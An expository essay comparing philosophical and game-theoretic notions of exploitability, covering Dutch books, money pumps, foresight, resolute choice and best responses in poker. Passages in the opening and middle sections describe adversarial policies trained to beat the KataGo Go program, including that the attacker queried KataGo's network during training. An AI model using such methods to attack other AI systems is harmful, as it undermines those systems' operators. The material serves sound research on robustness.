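# Exploitability between agents of unequal foresight and capability

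## What it means to exploit an agent

An agent is exploitable when someone can reliably gain at its expense. The agent may be a person, a firm, a computer program or an idealised chooser in a philosopher's argument, and the gain may be money, points or games won. Philosophers, game theorists and machine-learning researchers do not all use the word in the same sense. They differ mainly on whether exploitability is a fact about the agent alone or about the agent paired with a particular opponent.

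KataGo is a program that plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it loses to human amateurs. Researchers call it an adversarial policy, a strategy trained to beat one particular agent rather than to play the game well in general.

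The adversary exploits KataGo, but the amateurs who beat the adversary would have no chance against KataGo, and neither would most professionals. Calling KataGo exploitable without naming an opponent therefore requires deciding which opponents count. That decision also affects what a weaker agent needs in order to be safe from a stronger one, because protecting it against every conceivable opponent is much harder than protecting it against the ones it will meet.

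### Strategies, best responses and the value of a game

A strategy for a game assigns a probability to each available move in every situation where the player might have to act. In a card game, a situation includes only what the player can see, so the strategy must assign the same probabilities in all deals that look the same to the player. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Payoffs below are averages, because chance and deliberate randomising both affect any single round.

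A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a fixed opponent strategy. It isn't guaranteed to do well against other strategies. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on adapting to opponents in poker-like games, warns that a best response can become highly exploitable when the player has misjudged the opponent.

A more cautious player considers how badly each strategy could do against any opponent and picks the one whose worst case is best. The average payoff that this player can guarantee is the value of the game. The value is a single number because, in a two-player zero-sum game, the most that one player can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold that player (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020, *Approximate Exploitability*). A cautious player could therefore announce the strategy's probabilities in advance, but not the actual moves, without losing anything.

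A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization* (2026) credits the proof that an equilibrium always exists to John Nash in 1950. In a two-player zero-sum game, either player's half of an equilibrium guarantees that player the game's value.

In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move a third of the time. This guarantees an expected score of zero, the value of the game. But as Timbers and colleagues point out, the strategy only ties on average with an opponent who always plays rock, while playing paper would win every time. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, describe the same trade-off in poker, where the equilibrium player secures the value of the game but gives up whatever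 more could be won from a flawed opponent.

### One opponent, some opponents, all opponents

Let u(a, b) be the average payoff to an agent that plays strategy a against an opponent who plays b, and let v be the value of the game to the agent.

Loss to one opponent = v − u(a, b)

Class-relative exploitability = the maximum of v − u(a, b) over opponents b in a class B

Worst-case exploitability = the maximum of v − u(a, b) over all opponents b

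Take a player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Opponent always plays | Rock (50%) | Paper (25%) | Scissors (25%) | Average payoff | Loss to this opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | −1 | 0 | +1 | −0.50 + 0.25 = −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rock | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 | 0 |
| Scissors | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 − 0.25 = +0.25 | −0.25 |

The player loses a quarter of a point per round against constant paper, breaks even against constant rock and wins a quarter of a point per round against constant scissors. Against an opponent who plays paper with probability p and scissors with probability s, the player loses 0.25 × (p − s) per round. This loss is largest when the opponent always plays paper, so the worst-case exploitability is 0.25.

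If the class B includes only opponents who never play paper, the same player, with the same habits, has a class-relative exploitability of zero. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026), a paper on solving games by building up a set of strategies step by step, uses this relation as an accounting identity. Exploitability in the full game equals exploitability against the strategies in the set plus a nonnegative gap, which is the amount that strategies outside the set could add. In this example, the gap is the full 0.25.

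Taking the maximum over opponents turns a relation between two players into a number for one of them, much as "shorter than" becomes a measurement of one person when the comparison is always with the tallest person alive. But the tallest person is the same for everybody, whereas the worst opponent depends on the agent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who favors rock does worst against an opponent who always plays paper, and a player who favors scissors does worst against one who always plays rock. The number therefore still depends on an opponent, and choosing that opponent by taking the maximum means assuming it has full knowledge of the agent's strategy and whatever computation it needs to find the best reply.

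The opponent that exploits an agent most doesn't have to be a good player. A player who always plays paper loses a full point a round to one who always plays scissors, and so is four times as exploitable as the player it exploits. The Go adversary also exploits KataGo without being a good player. With one point for a win, none for a loss and colours assigned at random, the value of Go is one half by symmetry. A KataGo that wins fewer than 3% of its games against the adversary therefore has a loss of at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5. Against an amateur, KataGo's loss is negative, because it scores above one half. Wang and colleagues correctly infer that an adversarial policy sets a lower bound on exploitability, which is the maximum loss over all opponents. Wins against other opponents, however many, don't set an upper bound.

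Worst-case exploitability doesn't show how hard an agent is to exploit. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one losing line has the same worst-case exploitability as a program that always resigns, because the best response beats both every time. They propose also considering how hard it is to learn to exploit the agent, for example how much training the exploiter needs. That difficulty depends on the opponent's abilities, which the worst-case number leaves out.

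### Sure loss

Philosophers who write about rational belief and choice usually mean something different. In their sense, an exploitable agent is vulnerable to a sure loss, meaning that whatever turns out to be true, it ends up with an outcome the agent itself considers worse than one it could have had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example. Someone believes a statement to degree 0.51 and also believes its denial to degree 0.51. She treats those degrees as fair prices, so she pays 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true and 51 cents for one that returns $1 if it is false. Exactly one bet pays out, so she spends $1.02 and gets back $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the corresponding series of trades against someone with circular preferences a money pump.

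An agent can have either defect without the other. Suppose the rock-heavy player thinks his opponent is equally likely to make each of the three moves. Each of his own moves then has an expected payoff of zero, so he considers his mixture as good as any other. His beliefs obey the laws of probability and his preferences are consistent. He still loses an average of a quarter of a point a round to an opponent who always plays paper, but the loss is not sure, since he would have gained against one who always plays scissors. Even a long run of papers need not change his mind if he regards the rounds as independent, like tosses of a coin he is certain is fair. His beliefs can be consistent with one another even if the ones he started with were not sensible.

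The buyer of the two bets will lose two cents to anyone who offers her both, yet her worst-case exploitability in rock-paper-scissors can be zero. If she plays each move with probability one third, no opponent can push her average payoff below zero.

Betting is a game too. She could have declined to bet, so the value of the betting game to her is zero, and she loses two cents relative to that value. A figure for worst-case exploitability therefore covers only the game for which someone calculated it. But redescribing rock-paper-scissors will not turn a loss that depends on the opponent choosing paper into one that happens whatever the opponent does.

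An agent can also be open to a sure loss without suffering one, because inconsistent betting prices lose her money only if a certain kind of opponent takes advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the bookmaker may never turn up, that the agent may refuse to bet, and that the bets could run in the opposite direction. If someone bought both bets from her at 51 cents each, instead of selling them to her, she would make a sure two-cent profit.

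### Ways of being stronger

"A stronger opponent" can mean at least four things, and each of them is also a way of marking out the class B.

The opponent may have more information, either about the world or about the agent. A bettor who already knows who won the race can take money from anybody, even someone who has made no mistake in reasoning. The standard sure-loss argument excludes this kind of advantage. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (Armendt 1993) stipulates a cunning bettor who knows the agent's odds but has no information about the world that the agent lacks. Similarly, the best-responding opponent in a card game knows the agent's complete strategy but cannot see the agent's cards. Timbers and colleagues built this limit into their search.

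Longer foresight is a separate advantage. Foresight here means both knowing the offers to come and predicting one's own later choices when making the present one. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2019) models a player who can look only a fixed number of moves ahead. She uses a rule to assign a number to every position and chooses the move that leads to the highest expected number at her horizon, assuming she will play well in between. She does not know what lies past the horizon, and she cannot predict her own later choices, because she may abandon her plan once she is partway there and can see further. Her opponent sees the whole game and plans around her rule. This advantage also depends on information, because the opponent has to know the rule. Kroer and Sandholm concede that an exploiter with the wrong idea of the rule may end up exploited.

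Having more memory matters when the same players meet repeatedly. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* pairs players who can use different numbers of past outcomes in a repeated donation game, where a player can give up some payoff to give the other a larger benefit. A player who remembers only the last round needs four probabilities, one for each way that round could have gone. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* sets such players against a strategy called Gambler, which also uses the opponent's first two moves and so needs seventeen probabilities. Gambler can imitate any player who remembers only the last round, but such a player cannot imitate every version of Gambler. The formulas above do not carry over to these games unchanged, because both players can profit from cooperation and one player's gain no longer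 measures the other's loss.

Finally, the opponent may have more computing power. Two players can know the same facts about a game but differ in how much they can work out from them. Worst-case exploitability is defined in terms of an exact best response to the agent. Such a response to KataGo exists, but nobody can compute it, because Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions by the estimate Wang and colleagues cite.

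In practice, an agent can have one of these advantages and lack others. The Go adversary needed less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In one set of games it searched 600 positions a move against KataGo's 4,096 and won more than nine games in ten. Its advantage was information, because during training it could query KataGo's network on any position while KataGo's strategy stayed fixed. Which of the two was the stronger player depends on which advantage is being compared.

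### Three views of exploitability

On one view, an agent is exploitable if its preferences or beliefs have a flaw that would let a clever enough trader guarantee the agent a loss, even if the trader knows nothing about the world that the agent does not.

Game theorists more often treat exploitability as worst-case loss, which is how far an agent's average payoff falls below the value of the game when the opponent knows its strategy and responds as well as possible.

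On the relational view, an agent is exploitable only relative to a particular opponent or class of opponents. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on advanced AI, similarly calls an agent efficient "relative to you" when it makes no error that you could systematically predict.

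## Exploitability as a flaw in the agent's preferences or beliefs

The best argument for treating exploitability as a fact about one agent is that the exploiter needs to know so little. In *Dutch Books Coherence and Logical Consistency*, Anna Mahtani describes a traditional picture in which a bookmaker sees a spreadsheet listing the claims the agent has an opinion on and her credence in each, which is how strongly she believes it on a scale from 0 to 1. He knows nothing else about the world. If he can still construct bets that she will accept as fair and that are certain to lose her money, the fault must lie in her credences.

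The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined degrees of belief as incoherent if they are open to a Dutch book and coherent otherwise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### A Dutch book with three bets

Suppose someone has credence 0.4 that a horse called Ajax will win a race, 0.3 that Bella will, and 0.6 that one or the other will. Only one horse can win, so by the laws of probability the last figure should be 0.7. She treats her credences as fair prices and will buy or sell bets at them. A bookmaker sells her a $10 ticket on Ajax for $4 and a $10 ticket on Bella for $3. He also buys from her, for $6, a ticket that pays him $10 if either horse wins.

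| Result | Her Ajax ticket | Her Bella ticket | The ticket she sold | Prices paid and received | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajax wins | +$10 | 0 | −$10 | −$4 − $3 + $6 | −$1 |
| Bella wins | 0 | +$10 | −$10 | −$4 − $3 + $6 | −$1 |
| Another horse wins | 0 | 0 | 0 | −$4 − $3 + $6 | −$1 |

*Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (Rabinowicz 2014) gives the general formula for her loss as S × (P(A) + P(B) − P(A or B)), where A and B cannot both be true and every ticket pays S. If her credence in "A or B" had been too high, say 0.8, the bookmaker would have reversed all three bets and still made a dollar. Only a credence of 0.7 prevents him from guaranteeing a profit. Conversely, if someone's credences obey the probability axioms, no set of simultaneous bets at her own prices guarantees her a loss.

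The defect exists even if this bookmaker never turns up. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, treat him as a fiction representing the decisions an agent might face. In the horse race, the defect is visible without him because she values the Ajax and Bella tickets at $7 together and the combined ticket at $6, even though the pair pays exactly what the combined ticket pays.

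### Why the exploiter may know no more than the victim

Rabinowicz (2000) explains in *Money Pump with Foresight* why the argument excludes bettors with inside information. A loss is evidence about the victim's rationality only if the victim knows at least as much as the exploiter. The victim must also know the exploiter's intentions, including any plan for what to offer next.

Zollman and Dorst think this condition needs two changes. First, the agent and the bookmaker should have the same evidence, whether or not she has used it. Suppose she is looking at a coin that has landed heads but hasn't changed her credence of one half. A bookmaker who looks at the same coin knows more than she does, but it would be odd to forbid him to look. Second, the two should have the same reasoning ability. If the agent can't solve NP-hard problems, a class of very hard computational problems, then a bookmaker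 who can solve them shows nothing by beating her. Zollman and Dorst sum this up by requiring that she could have known, given her evidence and reasoning ability, that the bets would lose.

This equal-knowledge condition makes the argument harder to apply to unequal opponents. It rules out advantages in information, foresight and computing power, leaving only losses that an opponent no stronger than the agent could inflict.

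### Circular preferences and the money pump

The corresponding flaw in preferences is a cycle. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defence of such arguments, gives an example. You can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two in your coffee, or between two and three, and when you can't taste a difference you prefer less sugar. But you can taste the difference between one lump and three, and there you prefer the sweeter coffee. So you prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

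Cup x has one lump of sugar, cup y has three and cup z has two. You prefer y to x, z to y, and x to z. You start with x, and a trader charges 10 cents for each exchange. You pay to swap x for y, then y for z, then z for x. You now have the cup you started with and 30 cents less.

If you really prefer one cup to another, there should be some amount, perhaps a tiny one, that you would pay to get it. Gustafsson makes this a separate assumption of the argument. Given this assumption, you can't escape the pump by refusing ever to pay for an exchange, because the trader can set the fees low enough that they never outweigh your preferences.

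The coffee drinker isn't obviously confused. Rabinowicz shows that cyclic preferences arise naturally when people compare options in several respects and ignore differences too small to notice. This is one reason he hesitates to call such preferences irrational merely because someone could make money from them.

### Foresight stops the standard pump

The trader in the story knows his next offer but the coffee drinker doesn't, which violates the equal-knowledge condition. Suppose instead that she knows the whole sequence of offers in advance and reasons by backward induction. She works out what she would do at the last choice, uses that prediction to decide what she would do at the one before, and continues back to the present.

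The decision tree has three forks, and any refusal ends the trading.

At the first fork she can keep x or pay 10 cents to swap it for y. If she takes y, she comes to the second fork, where she can keep y or pay another 10 cents for z. If she takes z, she comes to the third fork, where she can keep z or pay another 10 cents to get x back, leaving her 30 cents poorer in total.

At the third fork she would trade, because she prefers x to z even after the fee. Taking z at the second fork would therefore leave her with x and 30 cents less. She would rather have y and 10 cents less, so she would keep y. Knowing this, she treats the first fork as a choice between keeping x for free and paying 10 cents for y, and she takes y.

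By the late 1990s many philosophers had concluded that foresight protects people with circular preferences from money pumps, and Rabinowicz had argued for this view himself. In a simple pump, a person with such preferences who foresees the later offers trades once and ends up with something she prefers to what she had. Rabinowicz shows that foresight protects her in pumps of any length, as long as a refusal ends the trading. She correctly predicts where accepting the first offer will lead, so she accepts only if she prefers that result to what she already has.

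### The trader who keeps coming back

Rabinowicz then found a pump that foresight does not stop. His only change was that the trader repeats any offer she refuses at the next stage, until he has made three offers in all.

The new tree has three stages with two branches at every fork, which gives eight paths. The payoff of each path depends only on how many times she trades.

| Number of trades | Number of paths | What she ends up with |
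|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | x |
| One | 3 | y, 10 cents poorer |
| Two | 3 | z, 20 cents poorer |
| Three | 1 | x, 30 cents poorer |

She prefers each row to the row above it, but the last row is plainly worse than the first.

At the third stage she will trade whatever she is holding, because the trader is offering something she prefers and there are no more offers to come. At the second stage, if she has already traded once, trading again will lead to x at a total cost of 30 cents, and refusing will lead to z at a total cost of 20. She prefers x, even at the higher cost. If she has not traded yet, trading will lead to z for 20 cents and refusing to y for 10, and she prefers z. So she will trade at the second stage in either case. At the first stage she can therefore expect to make two later trades whatever she does now. Accepting will lead to x for 30 cents and refusing to z for 20. She prefers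 x, so she accepts, and makes all three trades.

She could have kept x without paying by refusing every time. But she correctly foresees that she would not, so no first choice would lead to her keeping x, and this foresight leads her to pay.

Both trees have the same kind of agent, with the same kind of preferences and knowledge of what is coming. She loses nothing to a trader who leaves after her first refusal, but loses 30 cents to one who comes back. On this evidence alone, her exploitability would depend on whether the trader comes back.

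Another problem is that backward induction requires her to predict sensible behaviour even at forks she could reach only by acting irrationally, and someone who has just acted irrationally has some reason to distrust herself. *Money-Pump Arguments* shows how this distrust could protect her from the pump. Suppose she expects that if she accepted the first offer, she would then blunder and end up with y, whereas if she refused it, she would trade sensibly twice and end up with z. She prefers z to y even after the fees, so she refuses. Accepting would then have been irrational, which fits her expectation of blundering after it. Her predictions are therefore consistent, and she escapes the pump.

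### A pump without repeated offers

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) removes both the repeated offers and the need for this self-trust. The agent again starts with x, but now accepting a trade ends the dealings, and refusing one brings the next offer.

1. Pay 10 cents and keep x.
2. Swap x for z, with no fee.
3. Swap x for y, with no fee.

If she refuses all three, she keeps x for nothing.

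She would take y at the third offer, because she prefers it to x. The second offer would therefore be a choice between z and y, and she would take z. So her choice at the first offer is between z and paying 10 cents for x. She prefers x even with the fee, so she pays 10 cents for the cup she already holds. The trader never has to make the other two offers. She pays because she knows that he would make them and that she would accept.

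Gustafsson and Rabinowicz drop the assumption that the agent would stay rational, and go on trusting herself, after an irrational choice. They assume this only at points she could reach without choosing irrationally. Suppose that refusing the first offer is rational. Then she reaches the second still trusting herself. If refusing that one were rational too, she would reach the third and take y. But she prefers z to y, so refusing the second offer isn't rational, and she would accept it and end up with z. Since she prefers x with the fee to z, refusing the first offer wasn't rational either. The same proof does not work for the repeated-offer pump, because the reasoning there depends on what she would do after a mistake.

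If one cent never outweighs her preference between neighbouring items in the cycle, the trader can lengthen the sequence and open by demanding more than a million dollars, which she would pay.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz compare their pump with two others. Tom Dougherty's avoids backward induction. The agent starts with one unit of each good and makes three swaps, each of which she prefers to make whatever she does about the other two. This works only if the goods come in units and her desire for another unit doesn't depend on how many she has. In John Cantwell's version, an agent with cyclic preferences always ends up paying for something she could have had for nothing. That may not be the thing she started with, so she may end up better off than she began, and perhaps nobody profits. Cantwell's agent has the same defect as the others and her choice looks just as foolish, but it is hard to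 say that anyone has exploited her.

### Sticking to a plan

All the pumps above assume that the agent decides afresh at each choice. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that resolute choice is a better policy, which means picking the best plan at the start and then carrying it out. A resolute coffee drinker who faces the persistent trader might plan to trade twice, stop, and keep z. She then refuses the third offer, although at the start she preferred having x after paying three fees to having z after paying two. In McClennen's account, having made the plan changes how she values the options when she reaches them.

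Resolute choice works only if she can pick something from the whole set of options, and a cycle makes that difficult, because for each cup there is another she prefers. Rabinowicz distinguishes benign cycles, where the agent can still regard some option as worth choosing from the full set, from vicious ones, where she can't and so has no plan to stick to. A resolute agent with a benign cycle is safe, since she would never plan to pay and end up with x when she could have x without paying.

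Rabinowicz accepts that resoluteness protects the agent but denies that rationality requires it. He regards it as a form of self-control, which varies between people and tends to weaken over longer periods. If she cannot bind her future choices, she isn't irrational now for taking that into account.

Gustafsson's book relies on the principle that an agent's choice should depend only on the options still available to her, not on those she has already passed up. Resolute agents reject this principle. If it is right, a coffee drinker who prefers x to z even with the fee has no reason to refuse x because of an earlier plan. If it is wrong, the money pumps show only that circular preferences are dangerous for people who don't keep to their plans.

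### Deciding one thing at a time

Rabinowicz later claimed more generally that if an agent can do logic and arithmetic and would rather be better off than worse off, a bookmaker or trader can exploit her only if she decides issue by issue. She takes the three horse-racing bets only because she considers each one separately. Shown them as a package, she would see that taking all three loses her a dollar whatever happens, and that refusing all three loses her nothing.

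This also answers the suggestion that anyone open to a Dutch book must be logically confused. She can consistently think that each bet is fair and that the three together are bad, because the value of a collection needn't equal the sum of the values of its parts. Rabinowicz points out that a knife is more useful than a fork, but a knife and fork are more useful than two knives. A single bet on a logical truth seems to be an exception. If a ticket must pay out a dollar and she sells it for 90 cents, that one bet is enough to exploit her, but then she has either missed the logic or doesn't mind losing.

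Rabinowicz therefore thinks these arguments show only that an agent should keep her preferences free of cycles and her credences consistent with the laws of probability if she is going to make her decisions separately. He thinks this advice matters more for choices spread over time. An agent can easily consider simultaneous bets together, and would have to deliberately restrict her attention to judge each one alone, but binding herself to a whole sequence of future choices is much harder.

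The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that an agent in a persistent pump never picks an option that is worse than another one open to her. At the first stage she cannot choose to refuse all three offers, since she can predict her later choices but not control them. Levi compared the fees to a tax on her preferences, and being open to taxation is not irrational. Rabinowicz replied with a case in which she could settle the whole sequence at the start but never does. She then has a better option open to her, just as she does with simultaneous bets. Levi answered that ignoring an available option is itself irrational. That seems too strict, because everyone ignores most of the combined options open to them most of the time.

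Rabinowicz attributes the loss to two causes, the cycle in the agent's preferences and the agent's habit of making each decision separately. Both are facts about the agent, so his argument doesn't by itself show that the loss also depends on the opponent. But it weakens the inference from a sure loss to bad preferences, because an agent could avoid the loss by changing either cause.

### One mind or two

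A loss can also come from a disagreement between two people whose beliefs are each coherent. Suppose a couple share a bank account. She thinks rain is 70% likely and he thinks it is 50% likely. A bookmaker sells her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for 70 cents, and buys an identical ticket from him for 50 cents. The payouts cancel out, so the couple lose 20 cents whether or not it rains.

The point goes back to a 1991 paper by the philosopher David Christensen, and Rabinowicz extends it to preferences. Suppose the wife ranks y first, x second and z last, while her husband would rather have z than y. A trader gets her to swap x for y, him to swap y for z, and her to swap z for x, charging a fee each time. The couple end up with x again, having paid three fees, although neither of them has circular preferences.

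Christensen used cases like this to question Dutch books that unfold over time. The standard target of such books is someone who violates Reflection, the principle that her credence today should match what she expects her credence to be later. Suppose a woman has good reason to fear that something will make her too sceptical about a claim H by tomorrow. She thinks there is a one in five chance that tomorrow her credence in H will be one half. If that happens, she thinks now, the true likelihood of H is three quarters. A bookmaker offers her these bets:

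- Today, for $1, a ticket that pays $5 if her credence tomorrow is one half.
- Today, for $15, a ticket that pays $20 if H is true, with a full refund if her credence tomorrow is not one half.
- Tomorrow, if her credence is one half, he will pay her $10 for a ticket that pays him $20 if H is true.

Each bet is fair by her credences at the time, but she ends up down a dollar whether or not her credence falls to one half. If it does not, she loses a dollar on the first ticket and gets her $15 back. If it does, she makes $4 on the first ticket but loses $5 because she has in effect bought a ticket on H for $15 and sold it for $10.

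She can foresee this, so she might refuse the first two bets. The philosopher Brian Skyrms ruled out this escape by imagining a persistent bookmaker, who will make tomorrow's offer whatever she does today and who adds a small bonus to each bet. Refusing today would then gain her nothing and cost her the bonus. As Rabinowicz explains, she doesn't need backward induction to see that she should accept today's bets, because accepting them is better for her whatever she does tomorrow.

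Yet it is hard to find anything wrong with her present beliefs. She expects, with reason, that her judgement will deteriorate. The bookmaker profits from a disagreement between her present and future selves, as he does from the one between husband and wife.

Skyrms (1993), in *Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments*, thinks this looks persuasive only if we compare two sets of beliefs held on different days. In his view, coherence is a property of a whole strategy, which includes a rule for revising beliefs as evidence comes in. A single person may have such a rule, but a husband and wife do not normally have a joint one. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, also resists the distinction between simultaneous Dutch books and those over time. He argues that both kinds, as well as disagreements between equals, require what computer scientists call a Byzantine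 failure, an uncorrected fault that can set a value to anything. An agent with such faults is open to all three, so he sees no principled reason to count only simultaneous Dutch books against ideal rationality.

Skyrms's reply works well for someone who adopts a bad rule for learning from evidence. It works less well for the woman who expects to become too sceptical, because she did not choose that change as a rule. She does face a sure loss, but it is weak evidence about whether her current beliefs are defective.

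### Preferences with gaps

Some people have incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of things they neither prefer one to the other nor are indifferent between them. For example, you may be unable to rank an apple and an orange, and still be unable to if the value of one drops by a cent. If you were indifferent, the cent would decide it. Philosophers disagree about whether a trader can money-pump someone with incomplete preferences.

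A simple attempt at exploitation fails to guarantee the trader a profit. You have an apple. The trader offers to swap it for an orange, and then to take back the orange and a cent in return for the apple. You have no preference against either swap, so you might make both and end up a cent poorer. But you might equally well keep the orange, in which case the trader has only exchanged one fruit for another.

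*Money-Pump Arguments* describes a money pump that is meant to force the loss. Accepting any of its four offers ends the dealings. If you refuse all four, you keep the apple without paying.

1. Keep the apple and pay 1 cent.
2. Keep the apple and pay 2 cents.
3. Swap the apple for an orange.
4. Swap the apple for an orange and pay 1 cent.

At the fourth offer, you might accept or refuse. Refusing the third therefore risks leaving you with the orange at a cost of 1 cent, which is worse than the orange for nothing, and it can't lead to anything you prefer to the orange for nothing. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent accepts the third offer as a precaution. At the second offer, you would then be choosing between an apple at a cost of 2 cents and an orange, and you might choose either. So refusing the first offer risks paying 2 cents for the apple, and it can't lead to anything you prefer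 to having the apple for 1 cent. You therefore accept the first offer as a precaution too, and pay 1 cent for the apple you already had.

The argument depends on your being free to accept or refuse the second and fourth offers. Suppose that, as a rule, you never accept something worse than an offer you have already refused. Then you won't pay 2 cents for the apple after refusing it at 1 cent, or pay a cent for the orange after refusing it for nothing. You can now refuse the first offer knowing that you will end up with the apple or the orange without paying for either. The pump fails, and you still have no preference between the two fruits.

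Gustafsson considers a related objection, in which you are certain that you would break the tie in a particular way. He answers that such a rule can't make it irrational to choose otherwise when the time comes, because only the options still available should count. Defenders of resolute choice reject this principle. For anyone who rejects it, incomplete preferences look safe as long as the agent remembers what it has turned down. Cyclic preferences are harder to defend this way, because the coffee drinker in the upfront pump would have to turn down an option she prefers, whereas the fruit-seller's customer only has to break ties.

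### What the bookmaker may do

Even when the bookmaker and the agent have equal knowledge, we still have to specify how the bookmaker operates. Zollman and Dorst compare three arrangements, using two agents who both violate Reflection. Each has credence one half today that a coin will land heads. Tomorrow she will be certain of heads if the coin lands heads, and her credence in heads will still be one half if it lands tails.

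The first agent is unstable. Today she is sure that she will notice if the coin lands heads. Tomorrow, if it lands tails, she will start to take seriously the idea that it landed heads without her noticing. The second agent never changes her view of what is possible, but she doesn't always know her own credences. After tails, she is unsure of the result and doesn't realise that she is unsure. If she realised this, she could work out that the coin had landed tails.

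In the first arrangement, the agent posts prices and the bookmaker can buy or sell at them. Today he pays her 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Tomorrow, if her price for such a ticket is $1, he does nothing and collects his winnings. If her price is still 50 cents, the coin must have landed tails, and he sells her two worthless tickets for a total of $1. She loses 50 cents in both cases.

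In the second arrangement, the bookmaker proposes the bets and can choose later ones after seeing her replies. Today he buys ten of the same tickets from her for $5. Tomorrow he offers to sell one back for 99 cents. If she accepts, he knows the coin landed heads, and he collects on the other nine, so she loses $4.99. If she refuses, he knows it landed tails, and he sells her twenty tickets for $10, so she loses $5.

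The second agent can avoid both traps. If the bookmaker can learn how the coin landed from her price or her refusal, she can too. But once she does, she knows her own credences and no longer violates Reflection.

In the third arrangement, the bookmaker must commit today to every bet he will offer on both days. He can still exploit the unstable agent. The table shows what she gains or loses, in dollars, from two bets that do so.

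| What happens | Bet offered today | Bet offered tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, and she notices | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Heads, and she does not notice | −100 | +7 | −93 |
| Tails | +2 | −3 | −1 |

Today she rules out the middle row and thinks the other two are equally likely, so the first bet looks worth 50 cents to her. Tomorrow, if she hasn't noticed heads, she thinks the middle and bottom rows are equally likely, so the second bet looks worth $2. If she has noticed heads, the second bet is worth nothing either way, so she accepts it as fair.

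No such list of bets works against the agent who doesn't know her own credences. Zollman and Dorst leave open whether that makes her coherent. Her beliefs are the same in all three arrangements, which differ in whether the bookmaker can respond to what she does.

An agent's actions may reflect her credences only roughly. Someone with credence 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails would normally pay 75 cents for a $1 ticket on each and lose 50 cents. If her choices are noisy, she will sometimes refuse one of the tickets, so the bookmaker is no longer certain of a profit, though she still loses on average. One proposal for recovering the sure loss is to test how she would act without the noise, but the bookmaker is then betting against an idealised version of her.

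The money pumps depend on similar choices about the trader. The persistent trader has to make the right number of offers. If he made four instead of three, the coffee drinker would trade four times and end up with y for 40 cents, which she prefers to having x for free as long as the fees stay small. In the upfront pump, the trader gets nothing unless she believes he would go on to offer z and then y.

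Gustafsson asks only whether there is some possible situation in which the agent's preferences would force her to pay for what she could have kept. If there is, he counts the preferences as irrational in every situation, on the grounds that rationality shouldn't depend on whom the agent happens to meet. This gives a verdict on the agent alone, much as worst-case exploitability does, by considering every opponent in a class and checking whether any of them succeeds. Here the class consists of opponents with no more evidence or reasoning power than the agent.

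Because her own abilities limit that class, the same beliefs can pass the test in one agent and fail it in another. Suppose someone has credence one half that a huge timetabling problem has a solution, and neither she nor the bookmaker can work out the answer. Her credence exposes her to no bet that either of them could know to be a sure loss. If both of them could solve the problem, the same credence would be a flaw. If only the bookmaker could solve it, she would lose 50 cents on every dollar ticket and could never win, but her credence would still not count as a flaw by this standard.

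## Exploitability as worst-case loss in poker and other games

People who build game-playing programs want a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the choice of opponents, which a tournament can't provide. Program A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A, and luck can hide small differences between them. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) describes the alternative of calculating how a strategy does in the worst case. In a two-player zero-sum game, every fixed strategy has a single value for worst-case exploitability, which is defined without choosing a set of opponents.

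Zero exploitability is a guarantee against every opponent. Suppose two players' strategies form an equilibrium and one player switches to a different strategy. By the definition of an equilibrium, she can't raise her own payoff by doing so. The other player wins whatever she loses, so his payoff can't fall. He needs to know nothing about her, and the guarantee holds however far ahead she looks and however powerful her computer is. In the arguments about Dutch books and money pumps, the exploiter can use only what the agent could know or work out. The equilibrium guarantee doesn't need that restriction, except that in a card game she can't see his cards.

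### How to calculate a best response

A small poker game from *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) illustrates the method. Each player puts $1 in the pot. The first player gets a king or a jack with equal probability, and the second player always gets a queen. The first player bets either $10 or $1, and the second player calls or folds. If she folds, she loses her dollar. If she calls, the higher card wins the pot and the bet.

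Suppose the first player always bets $10 with a king, and with a jack tosses a coin to choose between the two bets. The second player knows this strategy but sees only the bet. For each bet, she works out how often the first player holds a king and how often a jack, and uses those frequencies to calculate what each reply would earn.

| Bet she sees | Chance of a king and this bet | Chance of a jack and this bet | Calling earns | Folding earns | Best reply |
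|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −$5.50 + $2.75 = −$2.75 | −$0.75 | Fold |
| $1 | 0 | 0.25 | +$0.50 | −$0.25 | Call |

Her best response folds to the big bet and calls the small one. The first player then wins an average of 25 cents a hand. The value of the game to him is 75 cents a hand, which he could have guaranteed by betting $10 with five out of every six jacks. His exploitability in this seat is therefore 50 cents a hand.

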